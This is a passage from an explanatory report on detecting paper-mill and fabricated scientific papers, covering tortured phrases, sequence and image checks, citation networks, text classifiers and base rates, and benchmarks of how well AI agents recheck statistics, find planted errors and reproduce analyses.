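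Investigators can also identify mill papers directly from advertisements, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a paper's title to be on sale before publication. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) collected offers for more than 4,000 titles or topics from social media channels and looked for them in conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering organisation. The search found 2,062 published papers, which made up as much as 23.5% of the papers at a single conference.

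This method misses many papers because mills change titles and often publish in a different journal from the one they advertised. Some mills don't name the journal in their advertisements. The Russian company described in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) revealed it only after payment.

Matching titles can also implicate innocent authors, because mills copy some of their advertised titles from published papers. One business in the BuyTheBy dataset noticed that researchers were monitoring it and added 17,763 fake contracts with titles based on existing articles. The researchers could identify the fakes because the listed price was zero and the purchase button didn't work.

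Some mills have help inside journals. In their 2025 study of organised fraud, Richardson and colleagues checked which editor had accepted each article in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names its editors. They flagged 45 of its 18,329 editors, mostly because far more of the articles they accepted were later retracted or publicly criticised than chance would predict. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Part of that gap is expected, since retractions helped determine which editors were flagged, but more than half of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted. One group of these editors sent most of their own submissions to one another.

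Mills also switch to new journals when databases drop the ones they use. In January 2018, a business called ARDA listed 14 journals in which it could guarantee publication. In March 2024, it listed 86. Scopus later dropped a third of the journals it covered from ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA then replaced a group of the dropped journals with new ones, so a blacklist of journals will always be somewhat out of date.

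In the same study, the number of retractions doubled every 3.3 years, much more slowly than the number of suspected mill papers, so the backlog of unretracted suspected papers is probably growing. Part of the rise in suspected papers may be due to more people looking for them.

### Tortured phrases

Some mills copy text from genuine papers and run it through a paraphrasing program to get past plagiarism checks. The program replaces technical terms as well as ordinary words, so "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril" and "deep learning" becomes "profound learning". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov named these substitutions "tortured phrases" in *Tortured phrases* (2021).

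Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener, a free website that searches the scientific literature for tortured phrases. In *Problematic Paper Screener*, Cabanac writes that the site covers 130 million publications every week and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. A paper appears in the main results if it contains at least five listed phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* notes that only 3% of papers with any match meet this rule, so a single match is usually weak evidence.

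The screener produces both false positives and misses. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, compares it with a new program that searches the articles' text directly. Of the first 200 results they checked, 48 were false positives, mostly because of how the database handles special characters and figures. Another 52 were misses, partly because the new program skipped figures, tables and references.

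People need to look at each match in context. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about tortured phrases, quotes so many of them that its author expected the screener to flag it.

The screener can find only phrases that someone has already reported. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) notes that the list reflects the expertise of its contributors. In early 2025 it had 6,545 entries, only 42 of them from the humanities and social sciences, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Mills that write their own text, or have a language model write it, leave no tortured phrases.

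A tortured phrase is good evidence that someone disguised copied text, but the data could still be real. Tortured phrases are also among the easiest signs for a research agent to check. The screener doesn't accept uploaded papers, but anyone can download its list of phrases and search a paper for them. The agent would need the full text, since the abstract may not contain any.

### Gene sequences and cell lines

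Many mill papers describe experiments on cancer genes. To measure a gene or switch it off, researchers use short pieces of genetic material whose sequence of letters matches that gene. Papers usually print the sequence, and a reader can look it up in a public database. If it matches a different gene from the one reported, the experiment can't have worked as described. Seek & Blastn, a tool included in the Problematic Paper Screener, checks for these mismatches.

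Cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing for experiments, can be checked in a similar way because many have a documented origin. Some papers use lines known to come from a different tissue than the paper claims, and others name a line with no traceable origin.

These checks are useful because they test a factual claim rather than writing style. But they apply only to papers that use such materials, and a mill can copy correct sequences from a genuine paper. Honest scientists also make the errors these checks find, for instance by mistyping a letter in a sequence or buying mislabelled cells.

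The *BMJ* team ran its text classifier on 873 cancer papers that earlier studies had criticised for such errors. It flagged 72% of them, compared with about 10% of all cancer papers, even though it had no information about the sequences or cell lines. The agreement between two such different checks is encouraging, but some of it may come from subject matter, because research on cancer genes is common both among papers with these errors and among the mill papers used to train the classifier.

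### Duplicated images

Mills also reuse pictures, such as photographs of cells. The same photograph can't show the results of two different experiments, so a match between papers is strong evidence that at least one is wrong.

Richardson and colleagues collected reports of such matches from PubPeer and linked papers that shared an image, which produced a network of 2,213 papers with 4,188 links. Papers in the same cluster were usually published around the same time by the same few publishers, as one would expect if a mill made them in batches from one stock of images. Journals had retracted only 34% of the papers in the network.

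Duplication inside a single paper is weaker evidence. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 20,000 papers, which found improperly duplicated images in 3.8% of them. At least half of these cases looked deliberate, but many of the others could have been careless mistakes.

Finding an image that two papers share requires a large collection of other papers' images, so an agent reading one PDF would miss the shared image even if it could inspect each figure with a multimodal model. The check also doesn't help with a paper that has no photographs, such as our invented knee-pain trial.

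### Authors who don't belong together

When mills sell authorship, a paper can end up with authors who have no obvious reason to work together. Pirelli found that the IEEE papers had unusually many affiliations per paper and that many had exactly six authors. In genuine research, a scientist's co-authors have often worked with one another too. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that this is less common for people linked to mills.

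*Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) argues that these patterns will remain useful for detection longer than clues in the text. A mill can easily buy better writing software, but to imitate a normal research network it would have to persuade or pay reputable academics to join in. This is plausible, although a mill could also sell authorship to colleagues from one department, who would look like an ordinary team.

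Some paper mills recruit locally, while others sell to anyone. *Beyond genuine collaboration* describes authors concentrated in one area, whereas Richardson and colleagues found articles with improbable international teams in journals that ARDA had listed. A rule based on either pattern would miss some paper-mill articles and flag some honest teams, including people working together for the first time.

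### Citation networks

Mills often cite their own papers, sometimes because customers pay for citations. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes a study of 33,159 cancer papers that found suspicious citation patterns in about 4,000. The suspect papers mostly cited one another, and within one to three years they received 50% to 100% more citations than other papers, though fewer people read them. An agent that ranks papers by citations would tend to favour them.

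A simpler approach is to look for papers that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether this predicts a paper's own retraction. The study used only what was known by the end of January 2024, then counted retractions among 10.5 million biomedical papers up to October 2026. The odds of retraction were about three times as high for papers that cited retracted work as for other papers from the same journal and year.

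The test still works poorly for picking out individual papers. Of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, journals later retracted nine. Many of the 1,000 were review articles, which cite many papers and which journals rarely retract. Leaving reviews out raised the number to 22. Of the papers that journals did retract, 84% had cited no retracted work.

These figures make the test look somewhat worse than it is, because journals had less than three years to act and some of the flagged papers may deserve retraction. Even so, an agent that discarded every paper citing retracted work would lose a lot of good research for little benefit.

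A journal's past retraction rate can be more informative, but only at certain times. When Mohasel Arjomandi ranked papers by this rate and moved the starting date back to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, journals later retracted 68 of the top 1,000 papers. With a starting date of January 2024, after the wave, they retracted one of the top 1,000.

### Formulaic papers from open health data

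Large health surveys publish their data for anyone to analyse, which gives mills an easy source of papers. A mill can pick one disease and one possible cause from a survey, test whether they are linked, and put the result into a template. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that mills also use open data as a starting point for made-up or altered datasets.

With 20 diseases and 20 possible causes, a mill could produce 400 such papers. If none of the links were real, about 20 would still be statistically significant at the usual threshold of .05. The mill could publish those 20 and never mention the other 380.

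The numbers in these papers would pass checks for impossible means and unlikely data, because the patients are real and the calculations are correct. The main clue is a sudden run of papers with nearly identical titles and methods, which isn't visible from a single paper. Honest researchers use the same surveys and often the same methods, so the format alone is weak evidence of fraud. A better check is to repeat the analysis with all the relevant years and patients, since an author looking for a significant result may have left some out.

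### Classifiers trained on retracted papers

A machine-learning classifier trained on papers that people have labelled as fraudulent or genuine can look for many textual signs at once. The *BMJ* team used its 2,202 retracted mill papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones to fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018. The model gives each sentence of a title and abstract a probability of coming from a mill, and the average determines whether it flags the paper.

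The model caught 87% of the mill papers (its sensitivity) and passed 96% of the genuine ones (its specificity) when tested on retracted papers and controls held back from training. On a separate set, which included mill papers identified by image experts, it caught 87% and passed 99%. Other classifiers have done worse. Mohasel Arjomandi cites 2025 work in which models using titles, abstracts and basic publication data were right about 60% to 70% of the time on balanced samples.

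The 9.87% of cancer papers that the model flagged isn't the share that came from mills. If p is the share from mills, then:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives about 7% using the accuracy from the first test and 10% using the accuracy from the second. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary genuine papers, false positives alone could account for every flag.

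The true rate of false positives is uncertain because the controls weren't ordinary papers. To keep undetected mill papers out of the control group, the team chose articles from four leading journals, from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and from highly cited Taiwanese research. These may be easier to distinguish from mill papers than routine articles in average journals.

### What can retractions teach a classifier?

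A classifier trained on retracted papers learns to recognise papers like those that journals have already caught. In the *BMJ* training data, the largest group of papers came from Wiley, mainly through Hindawi. Many concerned a few popular topics, such as small RNA molecules and lung cancer. Papers from a mill that uses different templates, or whose journals never investigate, would be largely absent from the training data. The flagged share of the literature peaked in 2022 and then dipped slightly, which might mean that mills had declined or just that they had changed their templates.

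The labels can also be wrong. Retraction Watch staff decide whether to record "paper mill" as a reason for retraction based on publishers' notices, which vary widely in wording. For a test of image fraud, *THEMIS* (2026) started with 1,432 retracted papers and kept only 41 after people had checked the evidence. Its definition was strict, so the excluded papers may still be fraudulent. But a model trained on all 1,432 as examples of image fraud would have learned mostly from papers that didn't clearly show it.

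Journals haven't caught most mill papers, so a random sample of unretracted articles would include some mislabeled as genuine, and the classifier would learn to pass others like them. The *BMJ* team chose its unusual controls to avoid this, but they made the classifier's accuracy harder to interpret.

### Do fraudulent papers use different language?

*Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, October 2026) measured how differently fraudulent papers are written. It compared 800 biomedical papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted ones. Each pair came from the same journal and year, and nearly all pairs were on a similar topic. Two language models used the retraction notices to identify which retractions were for fraud, and a third resolved disagreements.

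The study repeated a smaller one from 2016, which had found that fraudulent papers were written more obscurely than genuine ones. Both studies scored papers on jargon, abstract wording, words about causes, positive words and ease of reading. The fraudulent papers again scored as more obscure, but the difference was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score as more obscure than a randomly chosen genuine one about 58% of the time.

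Contrary to one part of the earlier finding, the fraudulent papers were easier to read. Markowitz suggests that mills may now write in a simple, formulaic way. The fraudulent papers also used fewer adjectives, perhaps because people who invent an experiment have fewer details to describe.

The obscurity measures classified 60.7% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, which used thousands of individual words and word pairs, reached 75.6%. That is still too low for judging single papers. If 3% of 10,000 papers were fraudulent, this model would catch about 232 of the 300 fraudulent papers but also flag about 2,530 honest ones, so only one in 12 flagged papers would be fraudulent. Markowitz likewise concludes that the models are probably ineffective for catching new cases.

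### How many flags are right?

A much better test would also be wrong about most of the papers it flags. Suppose 300 of 10,000 papers come from mills, or 3%, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 270 of the mill papers, but also 5% of the other 9,700, or 485. Only 270 of the 755 flagged papers, or 36%, would come from mills.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the table shows for the same check.

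| Share of papers from mills | Mill papers flagged | Honest papers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

The same flag should therefore count for more in some fields than in others. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR, but about 4% of those on long non-coding RNAs in the worst year. An agent could use an estimate of fraud in the paper's field instead of one for all of science. Such estimates are rough, because retraction rates also depend on how hard people have looked for it.

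Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would reduce the number of honest papers flagged to 97, and 74% of flags would be right at a base rate of 3%. A second check could also be run on the 755 papers flagged at 95% specificity. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first check's errors, 243 mill papers and about 24 honest ones would still be flagged, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right.

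Combining two checks works only if they use different kinds of evidence. If a text classifier flags a paper, finding a wrong gene sequence in it would add strong evidence. A flag from a second text classifier trained on the same retractions would add much less, because it would tend to flag the same honest papers.

### Bias by country and writing style

A classifier can treat writing styles or research topics common in a country as signs of fraud. The *BMJ* model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, 20% from Iranian ones and 2% from American ones. Mills may well have more customers in some countries, since universities and hospitals differ in how strongly they reward publication. But only 5% of the genuine papers used for training came from China, all from four elite journals, so they included very little ordinary research from there.

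The model's errors partly reassured the team, but they are weak evidence that it wasn't too quick to flag papers from China. Papers with first authors in China made up 90% of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all papers in the tests. However, half the papers in the tests were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so about 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese. If the model had ignored country, Chinese papers would still have made up about 90% of the mill papers it missed.

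The tests included too few genuine Chinese papers to show how often the model wrongly flags them, which is the error rate that matters for honest authors. If the rate were 4%, as in the first test, the model would have wrongly flagged about 12,000 Chinese papers, compared with about 76,000 if it were 20%. Checking a random sample of flagged Chinese papers by hand would narrow this range.

Some tools use reputation deliberately. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a project to detect retracted biomedical articles, prompts language models to consider the standing of the journal, the authors and their institutions, and whether the authors' email addresses look institutional. Mills sometimes use throwaway addresses, but honest researchers may use a personal one because they change jobs often or their university's email is unreliable. Models that rely on an author's name can also make mistakes, as chatbots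 did when they wrongly flagged Joachim Boldt's sound papers.

Polished, AI-sounding English is even worse evidence of a paper mill. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that about 20% of open-access biomedical papers used the word "underscore" or a variant in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2022. Many authors use language models only to correct their English, which helps people who write in a second language. Tortured phrases are fairer evidence in this respect, because an author with imperfect English would still know standard terms such as "breast cancer".

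### Screening before publication

Publishers can use evidence that readers never see, such as who else has received the same manuscript. Mills often send a paper to several journals at once, which a single publisher may not notice. The STM Integrity Hub, a shared service for academic publishers, compares submissions across companies while keeping them confidential. In May 2024, 12 publishers were using this check on 35,000 manuscripts a month and finding duplicates in about 1%, according to *A community driven boost for research integrity*.

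The Hub also runs tools from other organisations that each detect different signs. By June 2026 it was screening 200,000 papers a month for more than 50 publishers with 20 tools (STM Integrity Hub, *Text-Only Version of Infographic*, 2026). Nine months earlier it was screening 125,000 a month with 15 tools (STM Integrity Hub, *Text-Only Version of Infographic*, 2025).

According to both documents, publishers stop about 1,000 suspected mill submissions a month. That would be 0.5% of the papers screened in 2026, but some publishers have estimated that up to one in seven of their submissions come from mills. The Hub may be missing most mill papers, or its members may receive fewer of them. The figure of 1,000 may also be out of date, because the data in the 2026 document is still dated September 2025.

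Three journals are trying out the *BMJ* classifier on new submissions. Editors make the final decision and never reject a paper because of the classifier alone. They don't tell authors about a flag, since mills could use that information to change their templates. But this also gives honest authors no chance to explain.

A rejected mill paper may still appear in a journal outside the Hub, much as some of the false trials Carlisle found were published elsewhere. A research agent that retrieves the paper cannot find out that another publisher rejected it.

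## Can AI agents carry out these checks themselves?

AI agents can run many of the checks on a paper's numbers, and the best systems find most of the errors that researchers plant in papers as a test. They are less reliable at reading the right numbers from a PDF and at telling a harmless mistake from a sign of fraud. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary errors rather than fabricated data, and none of it comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

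To run GRIM, the test for impossible means, an agent must find the mean and the sample size, decide whether the test suits the data, do the calculation, and judge what a failure implies. A mistake at any of these steps can make an honest paper look suspect.

### Finding the right numbers

Kurate is a system that uses language models to rate the quality of published studies, mainly clinical trials. Vowels and Cummins (2026) compared the details Kurate extracted from 30 trial reports with labels from human experts. The system got 95% of the p-values right, 83% of the participant numbers, 76% of the summary statistics, and about 63% of the confidence intervals and percentages.

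If Kurate's errors were independent, it would get both a mean and its sample size right only about 63% of the time (0.83 × 0.76). The true figure may be higher, because 88 of the 120 numerical passages in the test contained more than one number and the experts' choice wasn't always the only reasonable one. Kurate doesn't run GRIM itself.

An agent can reduce these errors by checking each number against the paper a second time. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system for automated meta-analysis, prompts a model to find every extracted statistic in the text and mark any it can't locate. The model must ignore results the paper quotes from other studies and treat 3.77 and 3.78 as different numbers.

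This should catch invented numbers and misread digits, but it may miss a real number used in the wrong role, such as a sample size from the wrong group. Misplaced numbers like this were the main problem in the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked.

### When the agent uses the wrong sample size

Suppose our knee-pain trial was genuine. It enrolled 60 patients in the extract group, and seven dropped out before the final visit. The other 53 rated their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Their ratings totaled 170, so the paper correctly reports a mean of 3.21.

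The agent reads "60 patients" in the abstract and gives that number to GRIM. For 60 people to have a mean of 3.21, their ratings would have to add up to between 192.3 and 192.9. No whole number is in that range, so the program reports that the mean is impossible. The calculation is correct, but the agent entered the number of patients who enrolled instead of the number who finished.

This one mistake could affect every result in the table. About 38% of the two-decimal means that are possible with 53 people are impossible with 60. If the trial reported six unrelated outcomes for the same 53 patients, checking them against 60 would have a 94% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and several false alarms would look like a pattern of fabrication.

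The wrong sample size can also hide a real error. A mean of 3.22 is impossible for 53 people but possible for 60, because 193/60 rounds to 3.22.

The agent should look for the number of patients behind each mean, which is often in a column heading, a footnote or the diagram of who left the trial. If it can't find that number, it should record the mean as untestable. Trying every sample size from 53 to 60 would catch almost no errors, because 98 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur with at least one of those sizes.

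The agent must also check GRIM's other conditions, such as whether each score came from a single question. This information may be in a separate paper about the questionnaire. No published benchmark seems to test whether agents recognise when GRIM applies.

### Why code should do the arithmetic

A language model that calculates in text can make mistakes or give different answers for the same inputs, whereas a short program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect and rerun it.

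Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much running code helps AI reviewers find errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 reviewing systems. The errors included wrong figures, altered equations and false descriptions of cited papers. The table shows the share of errors that some of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

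| System | Numerical errors | Mathematical errors | Citation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 56% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 79% | 55% | 21% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 42% | 19% | 9% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 91% | 71% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 80% | 76% | 18% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 80% | 74% | 47% |

Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and open files, used the same Opus 4.7 model here. SKEPTHICAL, the team's own system, combines models from three companies. It always runs code to check numerical claims and fetches the cited papers.

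With the detailed prompt, being able to run code raised the share of numerical errors Claude detected from 79% to 91%. On the machine-learning papers, which had fewer numbers and equations to check, running code made no significant difference. GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors without running code, so a strong model can often find these errors without it. However, a reader then has no calculation to inspect.

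An agent's instructions should require each check, because an agent with the right tools may not use them. Given a one-sentence prompt for a referee report, Claude Code read the PDF and replied without writing any scripts. The detailed prompt led it to write 21 scripts across the astrophysics papers, but it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. SKEPTHICAL had to download cited papers, which probably explains much of its lead on citation errors.

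These detection rates may not carry over to fraud. Many planted errors contradict something else in the paper, which a careful forger would avoid. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers added "p = 0.08" to a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another. In the Zubeldia study, language models decided which errors each system had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

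### Mistakes that led to corrections and retractions

Testing on naturally occurring mistakes avoids some of these problems. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) describes SPOT, a benchmark of papers with errors that their authors acknowledged or that a retraction notice confirmed. The best system at the time found 21.1% of the errors.

The newest scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) reports results on 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model but divides each paper into parts and devotes more computation to the harder ones, found 89.7%.

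Some of the improvement comes from easier grading. The original grader required close matches to the recorded error, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description. Google also left out duplicated figures and similar image problems, which make up much of SPOT and matter more for detecting fraud.

The PAT score also doesn't measure how often the tool raised false alarms. In a survey of authors who had tried an earlier version before submitting to one of two conferences, only 56% at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. A common complaint was that the tool had marked a correct proof as wrong. False alarms are hard to count in SPOT because its papers may contain real errors that nobody has recorded.

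Language models can also spot some flaws in a study's design. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a 2021 paper about a system that recognised gestures in drone video with about 99% accuracy. The researchers had filmed only six people and had apparently put frames of the same people in both the training data and the test data. This flaw, called data leakage, makes a system look more accurate than it would be on people it hasn't seen.

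All six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the leakage without seeing one another's answers. They had to infer it from the method and the suspiciously good results, which is harder than checking a sum. But the prompt asked whether the results were free of data leakage, and Varga didn't test the models on a sound paper, so they might have reported leakage in a sound paper too.

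### A checker that flags almost every paper

Thelwall showed how serious this problem can be in a follow-up to the 2026 test of whether models recognise retractions. The same three offline models read about 34,000 articles from eight journals. Thelwall asked them whether each article contained "clear errors" in the design or application of its methods, and told them to leave out any they were unsure about.

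The share of articles in which a model reported clear errors depended more on the model than on the journal. Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal, and DeepSeek R1 in 58% to 86% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. In *Electronics*, for instance, the figures were 99% for Gemma, 90% for GPT OSS and 81% for DeepSeek.

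A flag from Gemma would be almost useless for finding fraud, because nearly every honest paper would get one too. Someone would have to calibrate the model by testing it on papers whose status is already known and adjusting it until it flags few honest ones. Because a yes-or-no answer leaves nothing to adjust, the model would have to score each paper or rank the errors by seriousness so that someone could choose a cut-off.

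We don't know how many of the reported errors were real. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found that some of the models' claims were wrong and others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to settle. Nobody has labelled the remaining articles, so we can't calculate the false positive rate or the share of real errors that the models missed. Many of the articles may well contain some mistake, since honest reporting errors are common.

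Even when flags are accurate, counting them won't separate fraudulent papers from honest ones if ordinary papers contain several genuine flaws each. SKEPTHICAL raised about seven flags per paper on copies without planted errors, and the judges considered only 3% to 4% of those flags clearly false. That share may be too low, because SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags.

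Flags about mathematics deserve particular caution. Across the leading systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% were false in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

Kurate's verdicts also need calibration. Kurate excluded 53% of 4,347 papers from use as evidence, most often for selective reporting or problems with registration. Vowels and Cummins acknowledge that nobody has yet compared these decisions with experts' judgements.

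### Manipulated images

Models have done worse at detecting image fraud. *THEMIS* tested 16 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on 4,054 questions. The questions covered three tasks:

- Decide whether an image is spliced from several pictures, contains a copied region or comes from an AI generator, and locate the forged part.
- Compare two images and identify how someone has reused one in the other, for example by rotating or flipping it.
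- Find a number or trend in the text that contradicts a figure.

Most of the questions used material that the researchers had altered themselves. Another 152 came from real cases in 41 retracted papers.

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 56.15%. The score penalises models that do well on some tasks and badly on others, so it isn't the share of correct answers. On the altered images, GPT-5 identified the type of forgery 53.5% of the time but scored only 24% for locating it. It scored 38% on duplicated images when the researchers had made one change and 17% when they had made three.

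On the real cases, GPT-5 scored 44% for identifying forgeries and 23% for identifying how an image had been reused. Among the seven models with published scores on these cases, the highest scores were 50% for forgeries, from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 50% for reuse, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. There are only 152 real questions, so small differences between models mean little.

The newest models tested came out in autumn 2025, so current ones may do much better. Software for comparing images would probably help too, just as code helps with arithmetic. But *THEMIS* made the duplication task easier than it would be in practice by showing the model both images.

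### Repeating the analysis

If a study's data are available, an agent can check whether they produce the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 studies. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper, one of its claims and a dataset, and told it not to reuse the published statistics. The model wrote and ran its own code five times per study.

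The model produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original authors in 80% of them, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. On the stricter measure, GPT-5.5 scored 34% and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, scored 31%. Some of the mismatches arose because the original data were unavailable and the team used data from a later attempt to replicate the study. Those data would rarely give exactly the same effect, even if neither the model nor the original authors made a mistake.

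Human researchers had already reanalysed 82 of the studies. Claude reached the original conclusion in 95% of these, compared with 83% for the humans. Claude's effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 40%, compared with 28% for the humans. Claude had instructions to test the published claim, while the humans could choose other reasonable methods, so these results don't show that Claude was the better analyst.

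An agent that treated every mismatch in effect size as suspicious would have flagged three-quarters of the 169 studies. Fabricated data can also reproduce a paper's results perfectly, so a match doesn't prove the data are real. The agent would also need to look for copied rows and impossible dates, as Carlisle did by hand. There seems to be no published test of how well agents do that.

### Checking trials against outside records

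Some warning signs can't be found in the paper itself. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. Its 21 checks cover journal notices, the conduct of the trial, the text and figures, and the results. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECT-AI, a tool that partly automates this checklist. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment that used GPT-4o to help with a different checklist, TRACT.

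INSPECT-AI handles four of the 21 checks. It looks for retractions, other notices about the paper, problems with the team's other studies, and late or missing registration. Researchers should register a trial publicly before recruiting patients, so that they can't quietly change its aims afterwards.

A small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the registration number and recruitment dates from the PDF. Ordinary software then searches the trial registries, the Retraction Watch database and PubPeer, and uses fixed rules to suggest an answer. For example, it suggests a concern if a trial began recruiting before it was registered. A person makes the final decision. In a pilot in late 2025, each additional paper cost less than 10 US cents.

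Reviewers agreed with the tool on 86% of 514 answers. They disagreed on 4% of answers about milder notices, 9% about retractions, 16% about the team's other work and 26% about registration. Registration was hard for people too, and reviewers agreed with each other about it in only 8 of the 18 cases where more than one assessed the same paper.

The overall agreement may be too high, because reviewers saw the tool's suggestion before giving their own answer. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some accepted its answer about retraction even though they were supposed to check the publisher's website. The tool can't check these websites itself, because many publishers block automated access.

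Some of the disagreements show why a person still needs to interpret the records. The tool linked one trial to a researcher with a retraction, but that researcher was a computer engineer who happened to share a name with one of the trial's authors. In another case, it raised a concern about a correction that only added a missing acknowledgement.

### What can an agent check today?

An agent with only the PDF can recalculate percentages, means, standard deviations and p-values, and look for contradictions between the abstract and the tables. It does this well if it runs code and has the right inputs. It should report where in the paper it found each number, so that a person can quickly catch a mistake like the 60 patients in our example.

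An agent with access to outside records can also look up retractions and registration dates, though matching authors by name is error-prone. To search for an image in other papers, it needs a large image collection. To repeat an analysis or look for copied patient records, it needs the study's raw data, which most published trials don't provide.

The newest models in these tests were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest models of late 2026 may read tables more accurately and run checks without being told to, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether they do. The image results are the most likely to be out of date. It is also unclear whether any of these systems could tell an invented trial from a genuine one when all the reported numbers are consistent with each other.

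## Do the checks still work when a machine wrote the fraud?

Many checks work less well on machine-written fraud. Most statistical checks look for slips that people make when they invent numbers, and software can avoid those slips by simulating a whole dataset. One detector built for AI-fabricated papers did well on papers from the model it was trained on and much worse on those from a newer one. Invented references are easier to catch, but they are often a sign of careless AI use rather than made-up data.

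### Why simulated data can look consistent

Someone who makes up a results table may type each number separately. Nothing then ensures that a mean is possible for its sample size or that a p-value matches its test statistic, so impossible numbers appear.

If the paper mill behind our knee-pain trial instead simulated records for 120 patients and calculated its results from them, the numbers would all agree and would pass GRIM and similar checks. These checks test whether the published numbers could have come from a dataset, but they can't test whether the dataset came from real patients.

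Simulated data can still be unrealistic, because real measurements are related in ways that a forger may not think of. In the retracted procrastination study, one clue was that students who proofread one document well did hardly any better than others on the next. But to see this, investigators needed the individual records and a genuine dataset to compare them with.

### Tables that a language model wrote

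A language model can also write a results table directly as text, with no dataset behind it. Such tables contain errors of their own, which Huang and colleagues built TAB-AUDIT to find. It relies on the idea that a model can easily copy a table's form, such as its headings and method names, but has no experiment to supply the numbers.

TAB-AUDIT uses a second language model to score the table's words and its digits separately. The score is perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts a piece of text. For a text of n units (words, parts of words or digits), it is:

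perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(unit, given the units before it)]

The tool subtracts the perplexity of the words from that of the digits and puts the difference on a logarithmic scale. A large difference suggests that the numbers are odd for a table with such ordinary wording. The tool also uses the table's shape and some simple statistics. For instance, on average, 42% of the columns in GPT-4o's tables rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in genuine tables.

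The main test set contained 1,012 recent language-processing papers by people and 976 papers that GPT-4o had fabricated from the abstracts of real ones. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the tool should flag about 5% of the human papers. At that setting, the best version caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o fakes in the held-back test papers, but only 21.8% of 197 fakes from GPT-5.2, a newer model absent from the tool's training data. A random GPT-5.2 fake still scored higher than a random human paper 88% of the time.

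If 3% of 10,000 papers were fabricated, the tool would flag about 524 honest papers at its measured false positive rate of 5.4%. If the 300 fakes resembled GPT-4o's, it would also flag 280 of them, and about a third of all flagged papers would be fake. If they resembled GPT-5.2's, it would flag 65 of them, and only one in nine flagged papers would be fake.

The mismatch between words and digits, labelled "the key feature" in the tool, was a weaker signal than the table's shape. Used alone, the mismatch ranked a GPT-4o fake above a human paper 64% to 79% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. The table's shape, such as its number of rows and columns, did so 96% of the time without using the values. Much of the tool's accuracy may therefore come from GPT-4o's layout habits, which later models may not share.

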